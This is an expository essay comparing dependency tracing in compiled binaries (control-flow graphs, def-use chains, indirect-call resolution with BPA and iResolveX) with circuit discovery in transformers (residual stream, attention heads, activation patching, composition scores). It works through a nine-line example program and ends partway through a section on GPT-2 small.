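# Control-flow and data-flow recovery in binaries compared with circuit discovery in neural networks

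## How values and decisions move through a compiled program and a transformer

Dependency tracing means working out which inputs, instructions and stored values an output depends on. Security analysts do it on compiled programs, mostly because they have the machine code but not the source code. In *Match & Mend*, Jänich, Sievers and Kinder (2025) repair known flaws in the software of routers, cameras and similar devices whose makers have stopped sending updates. To move a repair into the old program, they need to know which other instructions supply the repair's values and which jumps lead into it.

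Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of neural networks, ask the same question about transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer never had source code of this sort. Developers design a training process, which sets the numbers (called parameters or weights) that determine what the network computes.

### Instructions, memory and jumps

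A compiler translates source code into a binary, which is largely a list of machine instructions. Each instruction performs a small operation, such as loading a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. The processor keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, a small set of fast cells inside the chip. Everything else sits in memory, a row of cells, each with a numeric address. Compilation usually removes the programmer's variable names, so the analyst sees only registers and addresses.

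After most instructions, the processor moves to the next one in the list. A jump sends it somewhere else, and a conditional jump does so only if a comparison has a certain result. Some jumps compute their target while the program runs, which makes them hard to follow. Analysts divide the list into basic blocks, which are straight runs of instructions that the processor enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. They then build a control-flow graph by drawing an arrow from each block to every block that can come next.

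What follows relies mainly on two relations between instructions, one of which is data dependence. Jänich and colleagues use a standard definition of it, in which instruction J depends on instruction I if I writes to a register or memory cell, J reads it, and the control-flow graph has a path from I to J on which nothing else writes to it. This link from a write to a read is called a def-use chain.

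An instruction is control-dependent on a test when the test's result decides whether the instruction runs. Analysts find these dependences in the control-flow graph by checking the routes that follow each outcome of a test. The instruction depends on the test if every route to the end of the program passes through it after one outcome, but some route avoids it after the other. An instruction post-dominates a point in the program when every route from that point to the end passes through it. *Wherefore Art Thou?* (2026) presents Lumos, a debugging tool that uses post-dominance to find control dependences. Many tools combine control and data dependences in a single program dependence graph.

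### A nine-line program

The program below is small enough to trace by hand and contains both of the usual sources of trouble.

```
1  a = in[0]
2  b = in[1]
3  d = 0
4  if b > 10:
5      d = 1
6  c = 2 * a
7  buf[i] = c
8  e = buf[j]
9  out = e + d
```

The input `in` holds two numbers, and `buf` is a row of memory cells. The caller (the code that invokes these lines) supplies the positions `i` and `j`. The names and indentation are there to help the reader. Line 4 compiles to a comparison followed by a conditional jump over line 5. This gives three basic blocks: lines 1 to 4, line 5, and lines 6 to 9.

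Here are six runs, assuming that every cell of `buf` starts at zero.

| a | b | i | j | Does line 5 run? | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | yes | 7 |
| 3 | 5000 | 0 | 0 | yes | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | no | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | yes | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |

Raising `b` from 20 to 5000 doesn't change the output, but lowering it to 5 reduces the output by one. No instruction copies `b` into `d` or computes `d` from it, since `d` only ever receives the constants 0 and 1. The influence runs from line 2 to the test on line 4 by data dependence, from the test to line 5 by control dependence, and from line 5 to line 9 by data dependence. This kind of influence is called an implicit flow. An analyst using the simplest taint tracking, which follows a label on `b` only through copies and arithmetic, will conclude that `b` doesn't affect `out`.

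The variable `d` also shows why data dependence needs the control-flow graph. Lines 3 and 5 both write `d`, and line 9 reads it. If the processor skips line 5, line 9 reads the zero from line 3. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) states the general rule that the paths leading to a use determine which definitions can reach it.

Whether `a` affects the output depends on `i` and `j`. The value of `a` goes into `c` and from there into `buf[i]`, and line 8 then reads `buf[j]`. If `i` equals `j`, the two expressions are aliases, meaning they refer to the same cell, and each unit added to `a` adds two to the output. If they differ, line 8 reads whatever the other cell already held, and `a` has no effect. The nine lines don't determine whether `i` equals `j`. *Wherefore Art Thou?* counts a dependence whenever the write and the read *may* refer to the same location. This is a cautious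 over-approximation, which keeps every real dependence but also includes some false ones. The output also depends on the positions `i` and `j` themselves. Changing `j` alone took the output from 7 to 1, though no line adds `j` to anything.

Jänich and colleagues note that recovering an exact control-flow or data-flow graph from a binary is undecidable, so no procedure can do it for every program, although disassembly of ordinary compiler output has become increasingly reliable. *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (2025) reports that data flow is very difficult to generate at the binary level, especially between functions. Its team needed data flows for a tool and chose Ghidra to produce them after comparing the output of two widely used analysis tools, angr and Ghidra, with the original source lines.

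### The residual stream and attention

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron), so that after layer L the stream at every position is

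stream(L) = token vector + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer L.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this sum as central to the field because it lets an analyst split the computation into one contribution per component. The usual formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, only reweights the contributions.

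Line 5 of the program overwrites the old value of `d`. A transformer layer can only add to what earlier layers wrote, so that information persists unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading information and writing its negative.

Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head uses four matrices. Two of them turn the stream at each position into a query and a key. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

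weights = softmax(query · key / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A third matrix extracts a value from each position. The head averages the values using the weights, and the fourth matrix writes the result into the stream at the current position.

A head therefore matches tokens separately from copying their content. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors in models with one attention layer. Suppose a head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Queries from "in" and "at" both match "keep", and the content copied from "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

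An attention head is like a softened version of line 8 in the nine-line program. Queries and keys do the job of the address `j`, and values are the contents of the cells. Line 8 reads one cell, but a head reads a blend of all available positions because softmax gives each one a weight above zero. Elhage and colleagues also describe recording the attention weights from one run and freezing them, which amounts to holding the addresses fixed. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, the scores for the next token then become a linear function of the input tokens.

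### Neurons, features and circuits

The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, traditionally ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as then multiplying one fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

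Many neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, as we would expect with so little room. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit that a second model has learned to pick out, that stands for something a person can name. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis in the case of large language models.

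Researchers disagree about what the nodes of the graph should be when tracing dependences through a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence and that a network's own neurons are its interpretable parts. His main evidence comes from the last layer of an early vision model, where almost no neuron made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons there were easy to interpret. He presents his view as a working hypothesis, and a vision model differs considerably from a language model, though he reports that most neurons in very large models are understandable too. Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view from work on language models.

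Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. Elhage and colleagues found that two attention heads do this together in a two-layer model. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the stream at C also records that B came before. A head in the second layer, the induction head, attends from the final B to the position that follows the earlier B, and copies the C there to the output.

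To test whether a component matters, researchers use activation patching. (The word has nothing to do with the software patches that Jänich and colleagues install.) They run the model on one input, replace an internal value with its value from a run on another input, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure the change:

effect = score of the normal run − score of the patched run.

The procedure also works on the nine-line program. In the run with `a` = 3, `b` = 20 and `i` = `j`, the output is 7. Replacing `d` just before line 9 with its value from the run with `b` = 5 lowers the output to 6, an effect of 1. Replacing `c` instead with its value from the run with `a` = 4 raises the output to 9, an effect of −2. With `i` = 0 and `j` = 1, this second patch has no effect. A patching result is therefore specific to the pair of runs that produced it. Path patching replaces a value only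 along chosen connections, so that one reader of the value receives the substitute and the others get the original.

### Olah's comparison

Chris Olah, one of the founders of research on circuits, wrote the best-known version of the idea that the two fields share a problem. His short essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) describes a network's parameters as a binary program that runs on an exotic virtual machine, and sets out five parallels between programs and networks.

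| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| The program binary | The network's parameters |
| The processor, virtual machine or interpreter | The network's architecture |
| Program state, or memory | A layer's activations |
| A variable or memory location | A neuron or feature direction |

Olah argues that a neural network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them out. Ordinary software does too, but people can understand it because the code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description. To read either one, an analyst first has to divide the state into pieces that each have their own meaning. An analyst can't interpret a statement like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight without knowing which two things it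 connects. Olah therefore considers finding these pieces, the subject of the table's last row, arguably the central task. He adds that processors encourage tidy memory because their operations act on whole bytes, and that activation functions such as ReLU may encourage features to line up with neurons for a similar reason.

The table has no row for jumps because a standard transformer has no equivalent. Its layers run in the same order on every token, whatever the text. Control dependence, where a test decides whether an instruction runs, is one of the two kinds of dependence that binary analysts track, and it has no obvious place in the comparison.

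Olah's essay compares the two fields with complete understanding as the aim. Surveys such as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still build on the comparison, but that survey observes that most current research achieves only fragments of this goal. Full understanding was long the primary focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, but the team has since moved much of its effort to safety work that should be useful sooner, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Reverse engineers would recognize this narrower aim. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published his notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Yona told him that decompiling a whole program is a massive waste of time, and that the skill lies in finding the small part that matters, often by guessing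 how a programmer would have written it. Interpretability researchers can't make that guess about a network, because no programmer wrote it.

Florian Magin, who has worked on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, thought this picture left out the tools. He commented on the notes that manual work on binaries is feasible only because decades of engineering have automated so much of it. The main commercial and free tools (IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja) all run a similar sequence of steps before a person starts, which can take hours on a large binary. They build control-flow and data-flow graphs, infer types, and produce trees that resemble C code. Later steps find patterns in the graphs and replace each with one larger node. For example, a group of optimised instructions that copies a string can become a single node.

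Magin suggested that a network, viewed as a computational graph, enters this sequence somewhere in the middle. He thought the later steps might carry over fairly well, and wondered whether induction heads were a first case of a pattern collapsed into a node. He judged the earlier steps "far less directly useful". He called this an impression and said he had not looked closely at induction heads. In a reply kept in *All of Florian Magin's Comments + Replies*, Yona agreed that the graph is probably the most critical step.

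Magin seems right about the edges of the graph. An analyst of binaries has to work out where a jump can go, whereas a transformer's architecture lists every connection in advance. The nodes are harder to identify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides all reverse engineering into decomposing a thing, describing the parts and checking the descriptions, and it reports that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers. Yona likewise observed that software mostly represents its inputs in standard, familiar ways, while finding the representations inside a network takes a great deal of effort. Analysts of networks therefore still have to do some of the early work that Magin hoped to skip, because they must choose the units.

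### Idle code and busy networks

A reverse engineer can narrow a search considerably by ruling out code that does not run. In one of Yona's examples, an analyst wants to find the part of Photoshop that checks serial numbers. A wrong number brings up an error window, so the analyst sets a breakpoint, a marker that halts the program, at every place in the code that can open a window, and then types in a wrong number. The program halts only at the code that opens the error window, and the list of functions in progress at that moment leads back to the check.

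Breakpoints set on every component of an ordinary transformer would all fire on any input. Each head in each layer computes its attention weights and writes its output for every token, and each MLP also runs for every token. The exceptions are designs such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

Some tracing methods rely on most of a program being idle on any one run, whereas every component of a transformer runs on every input. These methods need not all fail on transformers, because a component can run without affecting anything downstream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU neuron whose input is negative. It outputs zero, which has the same effect downstream as removing the neuron. In the paper's other example, weights read from directions of the residual stream that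 happen to be empty on that input. The paper assumes that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or not to the same extent, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it makes use a matter of degree. A debugger can record whether an instruction ran, while an analyst studying a transformer has to measure how much a mechanism is used, either by patching or by an estimate that takes less computation.

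## Recovering the graph of possible steps

A debugger records which instructions ran on one input. To find out what could affect an output on any input, an analyst needs a control-flow graph that also includes jumps not taken in any test run. Building this graph is routine when each jump instruction contains its target address, but harder when the program computes the address as it runs.

### Direct jumps and jump tables

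Many disassemblers, the tools that turn a binary's bytes back into instructions, begin at the program's entry point and decode one instruction after another. When they reach a direct jump or call, they read the target address from the instruction, add an edge to the graph and continue decoding at the target. At a conditional jump, they follow both routes. Analysts call this recursive descent.

Recursive descent stalls at indirect transfers, which take their target from a register or memory. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, logged such transfers in running programs. Of the source-and-target pairs they observed, 47.5 percent were returns from functions, 34.2 percent were indirect calls and 15.0 percent came from jump tables. The rest were indirect tail calls, in which a function finishes by jumping to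 another function. Returns add little difficulty of their own, because a function normally goes back to the instruction after the call that started it.

A compiler may produce a jump table when the source code picks one of many cases by number. *SoK*, a 2021 study of nine open-source disassemblers by Pang, Yu and colleagues, gives an example from a real program. The code compares a number with 79 and goes to a default case if the number is larger. Otherwise it uses the number to pick an entry from a table, adds that entry to the table's address and jumps to the result. To resolve the jump, a tool works backwards to find the table's address and the register that holds the number. It then looks for the comparison that limits the number. A limit of 79 means that the table has 80 entries, each of which gives a jump target. Without the limit, the tool can't tell where the table ends.

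Pang and colleagues ran the disassemblers on 3,788 binaries. Dyninst and Ghidra resolved over 93 percent of the jump tables with an accuracy of around 90 percent. Some failures came from crude safety limits. Radare2, for example, lost 2,435 tables because it discarded every table with more than 512 entries.

The tools did much worse on indirect calls. A program makes an indirect call when it looks up which function to call at run time, for instance by finding a typed command in a table of function addresses. The tool angr resolved only 43 of these calls. Ghidra reported targets for 88,078, but it gave more than one target for only 131 of them, and its lists of targets were incomplete. Recursive descent alone missed 49.35 percent of the code on average, partly because so many functions are never called directly. To find the missed code, the tools searched for byte patterns that typically begin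 a function, but about a fifth of the function starts they found this way were wrong.

Those figures are five years old, but the standard tools still resolve few indirect calls. *iResolveX* (Santra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools' output with the calls that benchmark programs actually made. Ghidra's recall (the share of real targets it found) was 11.8 percent, and the commercial tool IDA's was 16 percent. A slow mode of angr that emulates the program reached 31.4 percent but timed out on the largest benchmark. The IDA version tested was only one release newer than the one in the 2021 study, so current versions may do better.

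### Why no method gets every graph right

Better engineering can't remove the problem altogether, because exact recovery is undecidable. If we add an indirect jump to a new block at the end of any program P, the edge to that block belongs in the exact graph only if P finishes. A method that always produced the exact graph could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

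A practical method has to omit some real edges, include some false ones, or do both. An omission can stay hidden for a long time. *No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program rebuilt from an incomplete graph runs correctly until it reaches the missing edge, and then fails. In dependency tracing, a missing edge causes no such failure, and the analyst never sees the influence that passes through it.

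Resolving indirect calls is also circular. To find where a call can go, the analyst has to use data flow to work out which function addresses can reach it. But data flow depends on which code can run, and therefore on where the calls go.

Suppose we change the nine-line program so that line 7 stores the address of a function f in `buf[i]`, and line 9 calls the function whose address is in `buf[j]`. When f runs, it stores the address of another function, g, somewhere in `buf`. The analyst can't know that g's address might be in `buf` until the graph has an edge from line 9 to f, and can't draw that edge without knowing what is in `buf`.

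### Block-based points-to analysis

Points-to analysis estimates which addresses each register or memory cell may hold. Block-based points-to analysis (BPA), introduced in 2021, makes this computationally feasible for whole binaries by dividing memory into blocks. *DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that a block might be one local variable, one array or one data structure, and that the analysis treats all cells in a block as equivalent. A write to one cell counts as a write to every cell in the block. BPA also assumes that a program never moves from one block to another by adding to an address, so it can ignore positions within a block.

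In February 2026, Zhang, Santra and colleagues, in *BPA-X*, extended the method from 32-bit to 64-bit programs. Both versions begin with a graph that has no edges for indirect calls and then repeat three steps:

1. Work out which function addresses may reach each indirect call.
2. Add an edge from the call to each of those functions, and an edge from the function's end back to the code after the call.
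3. Take account of the values that the newly reachable code may write or pass on.

On the modified nine-line program, the analysis starts with `buf` as one block that may contain the address of f. It adds an edge from line 9 to f, which makes the code of f reachable. The analysis now includes the write in f, so the block may contain the addresses of both f and g. The next round adds an edge to g. If g stores no further function addresses, another round changes nothing and the analysis stops. It always stops because the sets of possible values only grow and a program has a finite number of functions and blocks.

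Either edge may be false. If `i` and `j` differ, line 9 doesn't call the function that line 7 stored. If the nine lines run only once, line 9 can't call g, because line 8 reads the cell before f can write to it. BPA doesn't detect this because it doesn't track the order of writes within memory blocks.

Large programs produce many false edges. On gobmk, a program that plays Go, Zhang and colleagues' version listed an average of about 1,043 possible targets per indirect call in a typical optimised build. It included every target that the test runs reached, but its precision (the share of listed targets that are real) was only 23.9 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because a real target that no test triggers counts as false.

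BPA's soundness guarantee holds only if the block boundaries are right. A boundary in the middle of a variable breaks the assumption about addresses and can make the analysis miss a real target. In the same kind of optimised build, Zhang and colleagues found this error in about 12 percent of their boundaries in global data, compared with 36 percent for the original BPA. They took the starts and ends of functions from copies of the programs that still had their symbol tables, which an analyst of a stripped binary (one without names or types) wouldn't have.

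Better boundaries improve precision only slightly. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to find boundaries, which reduced the average number of targets per call by 4.4 percent. Their analysis was almost as precise as one that used the true boundaries, so most of the remaining false targets probably come from other simplifications, such as ignoring the order of writes.

### Giving each edge a score

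Santra and colleagues start with BPA's list of candidates and try to shorten it. Their system, iResolveX, first uses a small neural network to score each pair of call and function from 0 to 1 on whether they fit together. The score depends, for example, on how many arguments the call seems to pass, which of them look like addresses and whether the caller uses a returned value. The team trained the network on direct calls, where the right answer is known.

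The system then looks for function addresses by searching backwards from the call through up to 40 basic blocks, tables in memory and the code that calls the surrounding function. A candidate's score rises by 0.1 if the search finds it and falls by 0.1 otherwise. The system removes edges that score below a threshold set by the user. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate that starts at 0.55 stays in the graph only if the search finds it.

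| Stage | Average targets per indirect call | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BPA alone | 195.9 | 98.2% |
| With the network's scores | 158.3 | 98.2% |
| With the backward search | 109.2 | 97.8% |

iResolveX removed 44.3 percent of BPA's candidates and lost 0.4 percentage points of recall. The recall figures need some caution because they count only targets that appeared in test runs, and the team chose each program's threshold using 30 percent of those same runs. BPA would have scored 100 percent if it were sound in practice. Nearly all of its shortfall comes from memcached, a data-caching server, where it found only about 70 percent of the observed targets in three of the four builds.

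The program gobmk shows why an analyst would want fewer edges. It makes indirect calls for two unrelated purposes, to evaluate board patterns and to carry out typed commands. BPA mixes up the two groups of functions, so its graph contains 3,554 loops that the program can never follow, alongside 115 real ones. Santra and colleagues removed all the false loops and half of the candidate targets by raising the threshold, while recall stayed at 95.5 percent.

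A high threshold can also remove far too many real edges. At a setting that balances precision against recall, average recall falls to 82.6 percent. In one optimised build of the web server lighttpd, the average number of targets per indirect call drops from 34.8 under BPA to 0.01, so almost all of these calls have no target in the graph. The threshold therefore has to depend on the task. Santra and colleagues built a test program in which one of 232 paths leads to a hidden malicious function. The highest-scoring edges were all real but didn't complete that path. The full path appeared only when they lowered the threshold and accepted some false edges.

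Liu and colleagues also score every candidate edge from 0 to 1, using one model for returns, jump tables and both kinds of indirect call. They found that overlap between training and test data can inflate a learned method's score. An earlier system had a reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.6 percent. Its score fell to 90.92 percent when they removed duplicate functions and kept software packages from appearing in both the training and test sets.

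### Types, and decoding from every byte

Another approach matches calls to functions by type. If a call passes two integers, for example, its targets should be functions that accept two integers. Multi-layer versions also check the type of the data structure that holds the function's address. Du, Kemerlis and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods and found that compiler optimisations made all five unsound. Many of the target lists were missing or empty. These methods need type information from the source code, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the result doesn't apply directly to stripped binaries. It does suggest that recovering the types wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

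On common desktop processors, instructions vary in length, and the same bytes can mean different things depending on where decoding starts. Mirrorball, a system by Huang and colleagues, starts decoding at every byte and keeps every result that forms valid instructions, instead of choosing one. In its graph, any indirect jump or return may lead to any of the resulting blocks. Mirrorball uses this graph to build a new program, which looks up the right block in a table whenever it reaches an indirect jump. Except in some excluded cases, such as programs that modify their own code, the graph contains every edge that a real run could take.

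Huang and colleagues rebuilt 12 benchmark programs, and all of them ran correctly. On average, the rebuilt programs had 49.6 times as many blocks as the originals and took 3.74 times as long to run. The team calls this a negative result and considers the method, as it stands, unlikely to be practical. The method would also help little in tracing dependences, because a graph in which every return may lead almost anywhere excludes few paths.

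### Choosing the nodes in a transformer

A transformer's graph is nearly as dense, even though all its edges are real. The residual stream connects each component to every later one, so once researchers choose the nodes, they know the edges.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and many later papers treat attention heads as the natural unit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses heads, MLPs, the token embeddings and the logits (the model's final scores for each possible next token) as nodes. An earlier component has three edges to each later head, because the head's query, key and value each read from the residual stream.

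These definitions let us count the nodes and edges in the graph of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A head in the second layer, for instance, has 42 incoming edges from 14 sources: the embeddings and the first layer's 12 heads and MLP. The table compares the full graph with a coarser one in which each layer's heads form a single node.

| | One attention node per layer | One node per head |
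|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 26 | 158 |
| Edges into attention | 432 | 31,320 |
| Edges into MLPs | 156 | 1,014 |
| Edges into the logits | 25 | 157 |
| All edges | 613 | 32,491 |

The coarse graph is small enough to draw, but it would show the two-head circuit for repeated sequences only as a link between two attention layers, without identifying the heads. A graph with individual neurons as nodes is far larger. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, with more than 620 million connections from neurons in one layer to neurons in later ones. Features can also serve as nodes, but the researcher usually has to train a second model to find them. The nodes then depend on how well that training went, and the graph no longer comes directly from the architecture.

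The counts in the table also merge all token positions, although a head may matter at only one of them. Many automatic methods likewise give each edge a single score by adding up its scores at all positions. Haklay and colleagues show that positive and negative scores can then cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero and looks unimportant. They also show that an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

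To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct name, once letting opposite signs cancel and once preventing it. The two rankings differed on 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges. Rankings made with a single method on different subsets of the data differed on only 3.9 percent.

The remedy is to give each component a separate node at every position and to add edges for the information that attention moves between positions. At the level of attention heads, a 15-token prompt then has 2,370 nodes and nearly half a million edges, not counting those that cross positions. The circuits found in this larger graph can still be much smaller than the older kind. In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware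 circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the older kind and matched the full model about as well.

Treating each token position separately works poorly when sentences differ in length, because the fifth token of one sentence may have a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each sentence into spans by role, and each span becomes one position in a simplified graph. For example, "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The method adds up scores within a span, so they can still cancel there.

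At any level of granularity, researchers prune the graph by scoring its edges, usually by patching or by an estimate of its effect that takes less compute, and keeping those with the largest effects. Both fields now score edges, but a score in iResolveX estimates whether the program could ever take an edge, whereas a transformer's edges certainly exist and their scores estimate how much they matter on the chosen inputs.

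Binary analysts worry most about missing edges, because a single absent call target can hide every dependence that runs through a function. Network analysts instead start with a complete graph, which has far more edges than anyone can read. They can check whether they have removed too many by running the model with only the remaining edges and comparing its outputs with the original ones. This check covers only the inputs they try, just as test runs of a binary reveal only the call targets that those runs reach.

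## Following a value from where it is written to where it is read

Once analysts have a control-flow graph, they can work out which write supplied the value that an instruction reads. In a program this depends mostly on overwriting, because a new value in a register destroys the old one. Transformer layers never overwrite earlier values, so tracing a value through a network requires measuring how much of each earlier write a later component reads.

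### Reaching definitions

Compiler writers use the word definition for an instruction that writes to a variable. A definition reaches a point in the program if some path leads from it to that point without another write to the same variable. To find the definitions that reach each point, a tool works with four sets for every basic block B:

- GEN[B] contains the definitions in B that survive to the end of the block.
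- KILL[B] contains the definitions elsewhere in the program that B overwrites.
- IN[B] contains the definitions that reach the start of B.
- OUT[B] contains the definitions that reach the end of B.

The tool gets GEN and KILL directly from the code. It then solves two equations for the rest:

IN[B] = the union of OUT[P] over every block P that can come just before B

OUT[B] = GEN[B] ∪ (IN[B] − KILL[B])

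The second equation means that a block passes on the definitions it writes and any incoming definitions it doesn't overwrite. In the nine-line program, `d` has two definitions, on lines 3 and 5. The solution for `d` is as follows, with each definition identified by its line number.

| Block | GEN | KILL | IN | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 4 | 3 | 5 | none | 3 |
| Line 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
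| Lines 6 to 9 | none | none | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |

The last block can follow either of the others, so both definitions reach it, and the read of `d` on line 9 has two def-use chains. Only one applies on any run. The analysis keeps both because it assumes the processor can take either branch. If the caller never passes a `b` above 10, the chain from line 5 is false.

In a program with loops, a block's IN set can depend on its own OUT set, so the tool starts with empty sets and applies the equations repeatedly until the sets stop changing. Suppose the program jumped from line 9 back to line 1. The definitions of `d` from lines 3 and 5 would both enter the first block, but line 3 would overwrite `d`, so the block's OUT set would still contain only the definition from line 3.

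Overwriting keeps the number of def-use chains small, and compiled code often overwrites registers because a processor has few of them. If a straight run of code writes to one register 100 times and reads it after each write, each read depends only on the write just before it, which makes 100 chains. If each write added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, the first read would depend on one write and the last on all 100, for a total of 5,050 chains.

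This effect is weaker for memory, because the analysis can put an earlier write in KILL only if the new write provably goes to the same cell. Line 7 writes to `buf[i]`, so an analyst who doesn't know `i` has to leave every earlier write to `buf` out of KILL.

### Single-assignment form

Many compilers, including LLVM and GCC, rewrite a program so that each variable has exactly one definition. In static single-assignment form (SSA), every write creates a new version of the variable, with its own name. The lines that involve `d` become:

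```
3  d1 = 0
4  if b > 10:
5      d2 = 1
   d3 = φ(d1, d2)
9  out = e + d3
```

The added line is where the two routes meet, just before line 6. Its φ (phi) function selects `d2` if the processor came through line 5 and `d1` if it skipped that line. An analyst can now trace any read by looking up the name's single definition.

SSA also reduces the number of links. If four definitions reach the same ten reads, ordinary def-use chains need 40 links. With a φ function in between, only 14 are needed, four going in and ten coming out. But `b` isn't an input to the φ function, so an analyst who follows only these links will still miss how the test on line 4 affects the value.

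### Reads and writes in the residual stream

The residual stream is a little like a program in SSA form, because each component adds a contribution that no later component changes. But SSA gives each version its own name, while the stream adds all the contributions into one vector. In the equations above, KILL is empty for every layer, so every write reaches every later read at the same token position, and the analysis cannot rule out any of these connections.

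To see how much of a write a later component picks up, suppose that each component k has activations aₖ and an output matrix Oₖ, so that it adds Oₖaₖ to the stream. A later component reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix I. Leaving normalisation aside, it receives:

I × stream = I × (token vector) + IO₁a₁ + IO₂a₂ + …

Each earlier component has its own term in this sum. Elhage and colleagues call the product IOₖ a virtual weight, because it acts as a direct connection from component k to the reader, however many layers lie between them. When the writer is a single neuron and the reader reads only one direction, the virtual weight is a single number, the dot product of the neuron's output vector and that direction.

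A network with two units and a two-dimensional stream is small enough to work through by hand. The first unit writes a value p along (1, 0), and the second writes a value q along (0.6, 0.8). The stream then holds:

p(1, 0) + q(0.6, 0.8) = (p + 0.6q, 0.8q)

A later component that reads along (1, 0) has virtual weights of 1 to the first unit and 0.6 to the second, so it receives p + 0.6q. If p = 3 and q = 5, it receives 6, only half of which comes from the first unit. Unlike two memory addresses, which either refer to the same cell or don't, two directions can overlap by any amount.

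A reader along (1, −0.75) would avoid the mixing and receive exactly p, because the contributions from q cancel. This stops working when the writers outnumber the dimensions. If a third unit wrote along a third direction, a reader in two dimensions couldn't cancel both other values and still receive the first. Real networks have far more neurons than stream dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable, and many virtual weights may be interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

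A virtual weight between whole layers or heads is a matrix, and researchers often want a single number. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose. For a writing matrix W₁ and a reading matrix W₂ it is:

score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the reader picks up nothing the writer can produce. In the two-unit network, the reader along (1, 0) has a score of 1 with the first unit and 0.6 with the second. If we treat both units as one writer, the score is √1.36 / √2, or about 0.82, and no longer shows that the first unit's value arrives in full and the second's only in part.

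A pair of heads has three composition scores, one each for the later head's query, key and value. Elhage and colleagues computed all three for a two-layer model without MLPs, and subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. The only overlap that stood out was between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and the keys of the induction heads. They later found a bug in the software they had used to compute the scores. The corrected scores still show this overlap, but they also show more composition than before, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

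### Narrow channels between heads

The composition score works less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified heads that work together. Those heads didn't reliably score higher with one another than with random heads.

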